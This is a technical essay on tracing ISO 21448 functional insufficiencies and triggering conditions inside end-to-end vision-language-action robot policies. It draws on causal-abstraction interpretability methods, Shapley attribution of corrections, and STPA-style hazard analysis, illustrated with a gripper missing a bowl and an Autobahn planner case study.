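# Locating functional insufficiencies inside end-to-end robot policies

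## The ISO 21448 causal chain and the end-to-end robot policy

An end-to-end robot policy is a single neural network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into motor commands. Older robot designs split this work among separate programs, with one finding the objects, another planning a motion, and a third driving the joints. After an accident, engineers can read what each program passed to the next. With an end-to-end policy, they have only the inputs, the motor commands, and a very large number of unlabeled values in between.

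*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) gives safety engineers a vocabulary for machines that do harm although nothing in them is broken. The standard covers cars with driver assistance or automated driving, in which a camera can work exactly as built while the software behind it mistakes a road sign for a car. It traces such an event back to an inadequacy somewhere in the system. Engineers can usually identify the inadequate part in a car made of separate parts, but in a single learned network they first have to find out whether the inadequacy can be traced to a particular part, and what evidence would identify it.

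### Hazards without a fault

ISO (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency can be an insufficiency of specification, which is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behavior. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete rule for following distance lets the car follow too closely. A functional insufficiency can also be a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behavior, such as a sensor with too short a range.

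Both definitions depend on a limitation's consequences. ISO calls a limitation a *potential* functional insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behavior or to a failure to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse. An example of such a failure is a car that does not detect that its driver has fallen asleep. The word "potential" matters for learned networks because a researcher can find a weakness in what a network represents long before anyone shows that it made a robot arm move the wrong way.

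An insufficiency has no effect until a specific condition of the scenario activates it. ISO 21448 calls this condition the triggering condition. In its example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's low accuracy in telling signs from vehicles.

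The chain has one more link at the level of the vehicle's elements, such as a camera unit or a planning program. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, that element delivers something inadequate to the rest of the vehicle, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. In the braking example, the sign detector reports a vehicle that is not there. This false report then contributes to hazardous behavior of the braking vehicle. ISO distinguishes a single-point insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behavior directly, from a multiple-point insufficiency, which does so only in conjunction with insufficiencies in other elements. Harm occurs only if the scenario is one in which the behavior can hurt someone and people fail to control it in time.

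A separate series of standards, ISO 26262 on functional safety, covers faults. These include random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint, and systematic faults, such as a programming error that makes the software deviate from its design. The series addresses deviations from an intended function that is assumed to be safe. ISO 21448 addresses whether the function itself is good enough, on the assumption that engineers have already dealt with those deviations. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but separates the two because the measures against them differ. For a neural network, the separation is fairly clean in principle. If the processor multiplies and adds correctly, the network computes exactly the function that its weights define, so a bad command is a property of that function.

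A search for faults alone can miss a hazard that requires no component to fail, as an example from Qualcomm shows. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyzed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. The perception software has to confirm that the road is suitable. If it wrongly does so, the feature switches on where the driver still needs to steer. Under ISO 26262, they rated this event below the lowest safety integrity level because the driver stays responsible. In their SOTIF analysis of the same feature, they found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and used a tree of causes to trace it to a possible flaw in what the perception model had learned. The analysis was done on paper and doesn't estimate how often such events happen.

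### Why the remedy depends on the place

ISO 21448 organizes much of its work by the parts of a vehicle. Its principles include a sense-plan-act model. Clause 7.3, on the analysis of potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions, has separate subclauses for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for misuse. Clause 10 has separate headings for verifying sensing, planning and actuation, followed by the integrated system. Clause 8.3 lists measures to address an insufficiency, mainly system modification, functional restriction and handing over authority, usually to a human.

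Choosing among these options is hard without knowing where the insufficiency lies. For example, if a car drives past a stop sign at dusk, the camera may have delivered too little contrast, the detector's training data may have lacked this type of sign, or the planner may have given a correct detection too little weight. A better camera fixes only the lack of contrast, and more training images help only the detector. A functional restriction that bars driving at dusk removes the contrast problem, but a detector that wasn't trained on this type of sign will still miss it at noon. Handing over authority requires detecting the problem in time. A light meter can do that for dusk, and a monitor for unfamiliar images might do it for a new sign, but neither would react to a planner error that follows a correct detection.

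A manufacturer who knows only the triggering condition can still forbid operation under it, provided that it is the actual trigger and not something that happened to occur alongside the trigger in the tests. Modifying the system requires more knowledge, since someone has to decide what to modify.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the German car supplier Bosch, applies the ISO chain to neural networks and adds a link at the front, the "safety concern", which is the source of an insufficiency in the network. For example, a detector can miss a stop sign because the network is brittle and the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead networks. It can also miss the sign because its training data contained no similar one. The output insufficiency is a missing detection in both cases, but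 the countermeasures differ. Engineers can use adversarial training or a second type of sensor against the patch, and a monitor for unseen data to handle the unfamiliar sign. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that addressing the output insufficiency alone is not enough.

Their analysis covers only perception networks without a feedback loop, which limits how far it applies to robots. Such a network is one element among several, and its output has a predefined meaning, such as a sign of a given class at a given place in the image, so an engineer can check it against the scene. An end-to-end policy outputs a motion, and many different motions can be right for the same scene.

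### What the standards cover

ISO 21448 applies to robots only by analogy, because its scope is functions of series production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. The 2022 edition is still current. A working draft of its replacement, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, entered study on July 3, 2026, with the scope so far unchanged. Other industries that want the same ideas seem to write their own documents, such as ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, which is a committee draft.

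Industrial robots have their own standards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), numbered ISO 10218-1, covers the robot itself, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the applications and cells in which companies install it. Part 1 has headings for emergency and protective stops, monitoring speed limits, and limiting power and force. Such functions can hold an arm within bounds regardless of which program computed the command, so they need no diagnosis of the policy but also do not improve it. Part 1 excludes consumer household products and service robots to which the public has access, although these might also run learned policies.

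ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is the nearest thing to an extension of ISO 21448 for learned components, though it is written for cars. It extends the SOTIF concepts to "AI elements", which include trained models. It proposes a causal model for the sources of functional insufficiencies, derives safety requirements and risk-reduction measures from that model, and gives guidance on data sets and on safety analysis of the AI system. One annex concerns identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. But the specification covers machine learning in general, and its scope says that it does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO has also registered projects for a full series of standards on AI safety in road vehicles. The second, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, is meant to contain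 requirements that apply to any AI technology, and later parts are meant to refine them for specific methods.

### One control step of a vision-language-action model

Most of these end-to-end policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on many images and texts to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output robot actions. One step of control works roughly as follows.

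A camera takes a picture of the table. The network cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It also splits the instruction, say "pick up the black bowl and place it on the plate", into words and pieces of words and turns those into vectors. Many models add the current joint angles. The result is a row of several hundred *positions*, some of which started as image patches and some as words.

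The row passes through a stack of layers. At each layer the network updates the vector at every position, and the updated vector is the *activation* of that layer at that position. Write it as $h_i^{(l)}$ for position $i$ and layer $l$. In simplified form the update is

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + A_i^{(l)} + M_i^{(l)}$$

Here $A$ is the information that attention brings to the position from other positions, using a learned weighting of them, and $M$ is what a small network computes from the position's own vector. Because each layer adds to the vector it received, information can stay where it began, move to other positions, or do both. A word position can therefore come to carry information about the bowl's location without anyone having designed it to.

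Designs differ in how the model finally produces a motion. Some read the command directly from the last layer of the vision-language network, the *backbone*, through an output stage called an *action head*. Others add an *action expert*, a separate and usually smaller part that generates the motion from the backbone's activations. A common type of action expert starts from random numbers and refines them over a few passes until they form a smooth movement. The output is often a *chunk*, a sequence of commands for the next fraction of a second or longer. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first picture to success or timeout.

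Four families of models with downloadable weights come up often. Outsiders need the weights to record activations. OpenVLA, which a group led from Stanford University released in 2024, has about seven billion parameters and no action expert. It writes each command as seven symbols, which cover the hand's movement, its rotation and the gripper. Physical Intelligence released pi-0.5 in 2025. It joins a backbone to an action expert and can write the next subtask in words before the robot moves. Nvidia designed GR00T chiefly for humanoid robots, with a vision-language backbone and a separate motion generator. Hugging Face's SmolVLA follows the same general plan with only about 450 million parameters.

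Researchers often compare such models on LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks for one robot arm. Papers on VLAs usually report results on four of its suites, each with ten tasks. In one suite, every instruction is to put a black bowl on a plate, and the tasks differ in where the bowl starts. A program checks at the end of each rollout whether the bowl is on the plate, and the score is the share of rollouts that succeed.

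### A gripper that closes short of a bowl

Suppose the rim of a bowl is 50 centimeters from the base of a robot arm. The gripper comes down at 47 centimeters and closes without catching the bowl.

On a modular robot, an engineer can read three positions from the log: the perception program's estimate of where the rim was, the planner's target for closing the gripper, and the joint sensors' measurement of where the gripper closed. Comparing these with the rim's true position, found with a tape measure, largely shows which stage introduced the error.

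| Estimated rim | Planned closing point | Actual closing point | Part with the inadequate output | A change that might help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 cm | 47 cm | 47 cm | Perception | More training images of such bowls |
| 50 cm | 47 cm | 47 cm | Planning | A corrected rule for choosing the grasp |
| 50 cm | 50 cm | 47 cm | Motion control | A retuned controller, or slower movement |

Real logs are harder to interpret. If perception is off by one centimeter and planning by two, the fingers might still have caught the rim with either error alone. The failure then comes from both errors together, which ISO calls a multiple-point insufficiency. An arm may also stop short of its target because of a worn gear, which is a fault and therefore outside the scope of SOTIF. And while the log shows the engineer which program produced the inadequate output, it doesn't show why. The estimate could be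 off because of glare, or because the training images contained only larger bowls.

If a VLA performs the same task and its gripper closes at the same wrong spot, the log holds the camera image, the instruction, the joint angles and the chunk of commands, but no estimate of the rim's position, because no program had to output one. OpenVLA, for example, learned to reproduce the commands in recorded demonstrations. This training rewards the right movement but does not require the network to report the position of any object. The network may well compute something that serves as an estimate of the bowl's position, but that estimate would be spread over unlabeled activations in a form the developers did not choose.

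Several explanations then fit the same recording. The network's estimate of the bowl's position may be wrong. The estimate may be good, but the network may fail to use it when generating the motion. The network may have repeated a movement that was right for most bowls in training, without using the picture. With chunks, somebody may also have nudged the bowl after the last picture, so that the arm completed a movement that had been right half a second earlier. The remedies differ as much as they do for the car at dusk. More pictures of bowls will do little if the network already has a good estimate and fails to use it, and shorter chunks help only if the bowl moved.

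The ISO 21448 causal chain still applies to an end-to-end policy. A triggering condition, perhaps the color of this bowl on this table, activates an insufficiency, which leads to an output insufficiency in the form of a bad command. But ISO 21448 assigns insufficiencies to elements, and here a single element spans the path from the camera to the motor controller. The statement "the policy has a performance insufficiency" is true but hardly helps anyone choose a measure. To be more specific, an engineer needs a *location claim*, a statement that the failure arises in perception, in the choice of what to do, in the generation of motion, or in a named part of the network. The conditions such a claim must satisfy are a separate question, because a network that nobody divided into stages may not have any.

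### Failed tasks and hazardous behavior

Nearly all the published failures of these policies are failed tasks, many of them in simulation. A gripper that misses an empty plastic bowl by three centimeters and closes on the air above it has failed its task without endangering anyone. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behavior, and the same miss can be a hazard if the bowl holds hot soup or a child's hand rests on the near side of the rim. Whether a failure is hazardous therefore depends on the scene, and benchmarks like LIBERO don't include hot soup or children in theirs.

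A rollout can also be hazardous and still count as a success. If the bowl ends up on the plate, the rollout succeeds even if the arm swung through the space where a person's head would have been. Success rates therefore give neither an upper nor a lower bound on hazardous behavior. Abrecht and colleagues describe a similar gap for cars, in which a network that has never seen a certain stop sign mistakes it for a different sign that also orders a stop, so the car stops despite the error.

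A study that explains why a policy misses bowls in a simulator has found, at most, a potential functional insufficiency. To call it an actual functional insufficiency, someone has to identify a setting where the miss can hurt a person and show that the same weakness causes the miss there. Locating the weakness takes much the same work in both settings, so experiments on failed tasks are still useful to safety engineers.

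## What it means for a failure to have a location in one network

Engineers can check a modular robot's log for a part that received adequate input but produced output that broke its specification. That part is at fault, in the everyday sense of the word. A planner, for example, is at fault if it turns a correct rim position into a wrong closing point, but not if it passes on a wrong position it received.

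This rule depends on interfaces, where one part passes a value to the next and someone has specified in writing what the value means and how accurate it must be. Even for modular systems, these specifications are never complete. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody can specify a car's surroundings down to the pixel, so engineers can describe adequate input to a perception network only coarsely, in terms such as weather and road features.

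Inside an end-to-end policy, no document specifies what one layer should pass to the next. Layer 12 passes a few thousand numbers per position to layer 13. The input and the weights determine those numbers, but layer 12 has no specification to violate. It is also unclear whether layer 13 received an adequate input, because "adequate" meant that the value met the specification at the interface. The rule still applies to the policy as a whole, but not to anything inside it.

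An engineer might try to do without the document and call an activation adequate if the remaining layers would turn it into the right motion. Suppose that for black bowls the early layers encode the distance from the front edge of the robot's base, while the later layers read it as the distance from the base's center, three centimeters further back. If the rim is 50 centimeters from the center, it is 47 from the front edge, so the gripper closes 47 centimeters from the center and misses. Retraining either set of layers to match the other would fix this. If the early layers measure from the center for every other color of bowl, the engineer could call that the network's own convention and blame the early layers. That seems reasonable, but it still means choosing a standard, in this case the network's usual behavior.

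### Three meanings of location

In a network without interfaces, someone who asks where a failure arises may mean a step of the task, a part of the network, or a place where a correction would help.

A failure's *functional* location is a step of the task. The activations may lack the information that the motion requires, they may contain it without it influencing the motion, or the network may use it and still compute a wrong motion. Activations *encode* the rim's position if someone could compute it from them. The network *uses* that information if changing only that information would change the motion.

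A network can encode information without using it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is given one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Anyone who inspects the neuron can read the gender from it, but it has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input. Similarly, a probing experiment on a robot policy can find the position of an object that the policy encodes but doesn't use.

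The word "encode" also needs a limit, or no information would ever count as absent. VLAs are built on transformers, a type of layered network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations at every layer, if one ignores rounding. A reader of unlimited complexity could therefore recover the whole input from any layer of an untrained network. Researchers usually ask instead whether a simple reader, often one limited to weighted sums, can recover the quantity. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider this a decent guide to what later parts of a system can easily read, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

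An *anatomical* location is a piece of the network, such as a layer, a group of positions, an attention path or the whole action expert. An engineer can identify it without knowing what it does. A *causal* location is a place where a correction restores adequate behavior.

These meanings can locate the same miss in different places. Suppose the image positions encode the rim's true distance, 50 centimeters, all the way through the backbone, but the action expert reads the distance at the position of the instruction's last word. Attention in layer 12 normally copies the value there from the image positions. For this bowl, it mixes in a value typical of the training bowls, so the last word's position encodes 47 centimeters.

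The functional failure is that the network contains the correct information but doesn't use it. The error enters through an attention path in layer 12, which is its anatomical location. Causally, the failure has many locations, because corrections at many points rescue the run. Overwriting 47 with 50 at the last word works in layer 12 and in every later layer of the backbone. Adding three centimeters inside the action expert also works, although the action expert correctly processed the number it received. An engineer who tried only that last correction might therefore retrain the action expert unnecessarily.

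Overwriting the final command with the correct one would rescue every failed run of every policy. A rescue therefore helps locate the failure only if the correction was narrow, for example if it changed the encoded distance and nothing else. Making such a correction requires knowing whether any numbers in the network represent the distance, and which ones.

### Causal abstraction

The claim that an error arose in perception presupposes that the network has a perception step. Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network implements a simpler model with such steps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and the simpler model as *causal models*, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. In the network, every number in every activation is a variable. A simple model of the bowl task might have only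 three variables besides its inputs:

$$P = \text{perceive}(\text{image}), \quad G = \text{decide}(P, \text{instruction}), \quad C = \text{move}(G, \text{joint angles})$$

Here $P$ is the bowl's position, $G$ the intended action and its target point, and $C$ the chunk of commands. An *alignment* assigns to each of these variables its own group of numbers in the network, along with a map that converts the group's values into a value of the variable. The alignment may ignore the remaining numbers. The network implements the simple model if changes to the two have matching effects:

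$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple model, and $i$ is a change to the network, such as holding some of its numbers fixed. To get the left side, we make the change, run the network and translate the result into the simple model's variables with $\tau$. To get the right side, we make the corresponding change $\omega(i)$ to the simple model and run it. The two sides must match for every change that the alignment covers.

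Researchers test this with swaps called *interchange interventions*. For example, the bowl might be at 50 centimeters with an instruction to pick it up in the base run, and at 40 centimeters with an instruction to push it in the source run. Researchers record the numbers aligned with $P$ in the source run, then run the network on the base input, overwriting those numbers with the recorded ones. Under the simple model, the arm should now try to pick up a bowl at 40 centimeters. If the arm still reaches for 50, the chosen numbers do not control the position. If it starts to push, they carry the goal as well as the position. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of swaps in which the network and the simple model give the same output. For a robot, researchers also have to decide how close two motions must be to count as the same.

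A network can store a variable along a direction that combines several neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example in which two neurons hold two binary inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Overwriting one neuron disturbs both inputs, but after a rotation back by 20 degrees, each axis holds exactly one input. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by adjusting it until swapping values along the new axes has the predicted effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that such a rotation worked for a network trained to compare two pairs of objects and output whether both pairs match or both differ. Earlier work had found no groups of single neurons that represented "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", but rotating the activations revealed both.

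When a run fails, the standard for calling an internal state wrong comes partly from outside the network. Suppose a policy passes every swap except those with black bowls, where the numbers aligned with $P$ come out at 47 instead of 50. Strictly speaking, the network then implements a slightly different model, whose rule for $P$ contains an exception for black bowls. In that model, 47 is what the rule gives, so there is no error in perception. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that calling an internal state a misrepresentation depends on preferring one model over another that may fit the network better. They suggest preferring the model without the exception because it is simpler and may predict more, and because the larger system may treat the wrong output as an error and correct itself toward that model. Robot developers can add that the task requires the true position.

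### Competing explanations with perfect scores

More than one alignment can pass the test, though ideally at most one would. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two candidate algorithms, built from different logic gates, and found 159 ways to place them in groups of neurons that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR on their own without error. On average, the neurons in each subnetwork could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways.

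In a repeat of the search with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. This is a problem for claims about where a failure is located, because several incompatible placements can all have a perfect score.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, and a policy trained on thousands of tasks may have fewer rival explanations. Their data partly support this. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to about four. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, however, they found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last few layers alone.

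Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the alignment may use any reversible map instead of a rotation, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still produce every output, the network is large enough to match the algorithm's order of steps, and the network solves the task. Roughly speaking, such a flexible map can perform the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

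A policy does not satisfy the theorem's last assumption on the runs where it fails, so the theorem does not apply directly to those runs. But the same group also experimented on language models that could not do the task because their weights were still random. Using flexible maps, the group aligned these models with an algorithm for working out who receives an object in a sentence, and swap accuracy reached 100%. In a small network for comparing pairs, the researchers used rotations to find the intermediate variables in the early layers, but could largely no longer find them in the third. With flexible maps, they found the variables almost perfectly in every layer, so where the variables appeared to be depended on which maps the researchers allowed.

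Allowing only rotations or other linear maps is not a full safeguard. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this restriction attractive because linear maps succeeded roughly to the degree that training had taught the network its task, but they say they cannot justify it formally. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe how a linear map can link two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. In a robot policy, one direction might separate black bowls from white ones, while another shifts the gripper by three centimeters. Swapping color through a map that joins them would move the gripper, even if color never affects the reach in normal operation.

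They found such a case in Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters that adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. The simple model of addition has a variable for the carried 1. The ones digits produce a carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so swapping that variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment, they found a two-dimensional part of the activations where such swaps worked well. But when they deleted this part, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The carry had a location there in the causal sense, because changing that part controlled the answer, but the model probably doesn't normally handle the carry there. The evidence is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for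 a deleted part.

Some researchers do not consider such cases a defect. In an earlier dispute over a similar effect, Makelov and colleagues called it an illusion when a swap works through a direction normally disconnected from the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also argued that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and control the network. On this pragmatic view, a unique explanation may not be necessary.

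The pragmatic view is largely sufficient for choosing a safety measure. If two explanations recommend the same retraining data, nobody has to choose between them. The choice matters if one places the failure in the backbone and the other in the action expert, because the two may then make different predictions about new objects. The flexible maps generalized poorly. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested them on sentences with names that had not occurred in training, swap accuracy was low. An alignment that uses a simple map, still works on unfamiliar bowls and identifies a part whose deletion harms the behavior has passed tests that many alternatives would fail, though other alignments may pass them too.

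### When neither correction is enough

Even a perfect alignment would not guarantee one location per failure. Suppose engineers can correct the perceived position of the bowl and the timing of the grasp inside a policy, and they test these corrections on 100 failed runs. Correcting position rescues 30 runs, correcting timing rescues 25, and correcting both rescues 90, far more than the sum of 55.

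How many failures were due to position? If the engineers correct position first, it gets credit for 30 runs and timing for the 60 that follow. If they correct timing first, timing gets 25 and position gets 65. Nothing in the data favors either order. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperating group, averages over the orders:

$$\text{position: } \frac{30 + 65}{2} = 47.5 \qquad\qquad \text{timing: } \frac{60 + 25}{2} = 42.5$$

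The two shares add up to 90, as they should. Correcting position rescues 30 runs if the timing is left as it is, and 65 more if the timing has already been corrected. The 47.5 is the average of these two numbers, not the number of runs that any correction would rescue.

The average also hides how the individual runs failed. Assume that a correction that rescues a run still does so when the other is added. The totals then fit several breakdowns, of which these are the two extremes:

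| What rescues the run | No overlap | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the position correction | 30 | 5 |
| Only the timing correction | 25 | 0 |
| Either correction alone | 0 | 25 |
| Both corrections together, neither alone | 35 | 60 |
| Neither, even together | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value for position | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Shapley value for timing | 42.5 | 42.5 |

The Shapley values are identical because the method splits the credit equally between the two corrections, whether either one alone would fix the run or the run needs both. The difference matters to an engineer, who can make whichever correction is easier in the first case but has to make both in the second. Recording the outcome of each correction run by run would distinguish the two cases. In this example, at least 35 of the 100 failures need both corrections.

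If a policy computes the timing of the grasp from the perceived position, correcting the position also changes the timing. The engineers have to state whether they let the timing change or held it at its old value, because this choice can affect the number of rescued runs.

When a run needs both corrections to succeed, saying "the failure is in perception" is true if it means that the run would still have failed without the perception correction, but false if it means that this correction alone would have been enough. The same applies to "the failure is in timing". ISO calls the modular version of this a multiple-point insufficiency. Locating the corresponding failure in a network means naming both places together. A claim about only one of them needs a condition, such as "with the timing already corrected, correcting the perceived position rescues this run".

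## Safety analysis on paper, before any test

Engineers can start tracing the ISO 21448 causal chain before a car or robot moves. They read the design and ask which parts might be inadequate, under what conditions, and who could get hurt. Most of the methods the standard suggests for this suit designs made of separate parts. Applying them to a planner with well-defined inputs and outputs shows how much they can achieve and which of them still work on a single network.

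### A planner with specified inputs

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines a motion planner for the German Autobahn. The planner uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds, it predicts how the car would move over the next six seconds and searches for the best trajectory within set limits, such as the lane boundaries and a safe distance from other cars. Other modules supply a map, a list of nearby objects with their predicted movements, the car's state and the road's friction. A tracking controller then steers and brakes the car along the trajectory.

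Conrad and Schildbach treated the planner as a component that a supplier develops without knowing the finished vehicle, so they had to write down what it could rely on. The planner may assume that all its inputs are current and correct. Within 30 milliseconds, it must deliver a trajectory that the car can physically follow without hitting anything. A learned network has no such interface between its layers.

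The analysis produced 14 numbered insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions. One insufficiency is the six-second horizon. If the end of a traffic jam lies just beyond it and the car can't change lanes, the car may be going too fast to stop in time. The limit follows from the number of steps the planner looks ahead, $N_p = 120$, the length of a step, $t_s = 0.05$ seconds, and the available deceleration $a$:

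$$v_{\max} = N_p \, t_s \, a = 6\,\text{s} \cdot a$$

At 130 km/h, the car has to brake at about 6 m/s² to stop within the six-second horizon. But the initial design allowed friction coefficients as low as 0.15, which permit braking at only about 1.5 m/s². At that rate, the car can stop in time only from speeds up to about 32 km/h. Conrad and Schildbach therefore tied the permitted speed to this formula and excluded temperatures below 4°C. The insufficiency can be located exactly in this case because it is a single number in the design.

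They addressed other insufficiencies by changing the planner. For example, its simplified tire model may produce trajectories that the car can't follow on ice, so they proposed a backup planner with a more accurate model, running on a separate computer. They turned the problems that the planner couldn't handle alone into requirements on the rest of the vehicle. The carmaker has to ensure that other parts detect wrong-way drivers, recognize when traffic must form a lane for ambulances, and estimate friction cautiously.

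Many entries in the list are still only possibilities. Conrad and Schildbach expected trouble from combinations of extreme values, such as the strongest side wind on the steepest banked curve, but left the large simulation study that would confirm it to others. They also listed an insufficiency with no known trigger, in which the solver finds no trajectory although one exists. Even though the system had separate parts, they could not say whether many common triggering conditions in the literature would activate an insufficiency in the planner or somewhere else. Dirty lane markings, for example, might cause errors in the map module, the planner, or both.

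For an end-to-end policy, the methods that start from the scene remain largely usable, while those that start from the design lose most of their material:

| Method | Example from the planner | What remains for a single network |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions and use cases | A jam just beyond the six-second horizon | Hazardous scenes, without a link to a part |
| Boundary values | Strongest wind on the steepest bank | Extreme values of light, object size or load |
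| Common triggering conditions | Direct sunlight on lane markings | Lists from similar robots |
| Architecture and dependencies | Planner and tracking controller make the car oscillate | Links from camera to network and from network to motors |
| Algorithm and its outputs | A solver flag for "no trajectory exists" | Training objective, network layout and output format, but no readable rule |

The solver flag would be a particular loss because it lets the vehicle switch to the backup when the planner finds no acceptable trajectory. A typical VLA outputs a chunk of commands for every image, even when no safe motion exists.

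### Errors over time

Harm often requires a sequence of wrong outputs, although pairing a condition with an insufficiency can suggest that one is enough. Suppose a car approaches a stopped truck at 20 meters per second, and its detector processes ten images per second. The truck comes into range at 100 meters, and the car needs 25 meters to stop with full braking at 8 m/s². If we ignore reaction delays, the detector can miss the truck in the first 37 images, during which the car travels 74 meters, and the car still stops with a meter to spare. After 38 misses, the car hits the truck at 4 meters per second, and after 44, at about 14 meters per second.

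An engineer can work backward from the crash to find which errors matter at each interface. To cause the crash, the planner must fail to brake for about 3.8 seconds. If it brakes for every obstacle it receives, the module that tracks objects must have omitted the truck for that long. If this tracker keeps an object on its list for half a second after the last detection, a detector that misses every second image causes no harm. But a detector that misses the truck in the first 38 images after it comes into range does cause a crash, because the tracker has not yet added it to its list.

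These steps are possible because the planner and the tracker are ordinary programs with known rules. If the detector is a neural network, the derivation stops there, because nobody can work out on paper which images lead to 38 misses in a row. Engineers can instead use recordings to estimate how often such streaks occur for each vehicle type and weather condition. They can then compare that rate with a safety target, even if they never learn what triggered the misses.

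With an end-to-end policy, the backward derivation stops after one step. Engineers can calculate which sequences of commands are hazardous, but the next step back leads into the network. The calculation helps them decide which moments to examine. An arm that is three centimeters off course while still high above a bowl can correct itself after the next camera image. The same error in the chunk of commands that closes the gripper leaves no time for a correction, so the search for a cause should begin there.

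### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, requires less knowledge of the parts, because it treats a system as a set of control loops. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams the control structure, showing each controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe because the controller omits it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst writes *causal scenarios* that explain how the controller could act this way, and turns them into safety requirements.

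For the robot arm, the loss might be a scalded person and the hazard a bowl of hot soup tipping over next to someone. An unsafe control action would be closing the gripper before it reaches the rim and continuing the movement, which could knock the bowl over. The analyst can link a missed grasp to an injury in this way even with the entire policy drawn as a single box.

The causal scenarios are harder to write. STPA distinguishes among inadequate feedback, a wrong *process model* (the controller's picture of what it controls), and a flawed rule for choosing commands. For the bowl, the analyst could list steam on the camera, a wrong estimate of the rim's position, or a gripper that closes too early despite a correct estimate. The last two assume that the network keeps an estimate separate from its rule for acting, and including a process model in the diagram does not show that it does.

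*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies an extended form of STPA to end-to-end driving. The usual diagram shows the whole driving system as one controller, which they argue hides interactions inside the model and neglects its development. Their diagram covers scene design, data preparation, training, verification and deployment. It also shows separate modules within the model for perception, for navigation, and for prediction and planning.

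The paper can draw these modules because it analyzes *modular* end-to-end systems, whose developers train the submodules together but keep explicit interfaces between them. It mentions the *monolithic* alternative, a single model from the sensors to the actuators, but does not analyze it. OpenVLA is much closer to the monolithic design. The paper's claim to decompose the "black box" therefore holds for systems that were already designed as separate modules.

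Kou and colleagues used the example of a highway function that drives the car itself but may ask the driver to take over. They listed four losses, from injury to a decline in users' trust, and six hazards, such as failing to keep a safe distance. They then gave 14 representative unsafe control actions. In one of them, training leaves the perception module poor at detecting small obstacles such as debris or lost cargo. They offered three causal scenarios: too few examples in the training data, poor labels for small objects, and a network design that extracts too little detail from small moving targets. From these they derived requirements for a dedicated data set with labeling standards and a network that processes the image at several scales.

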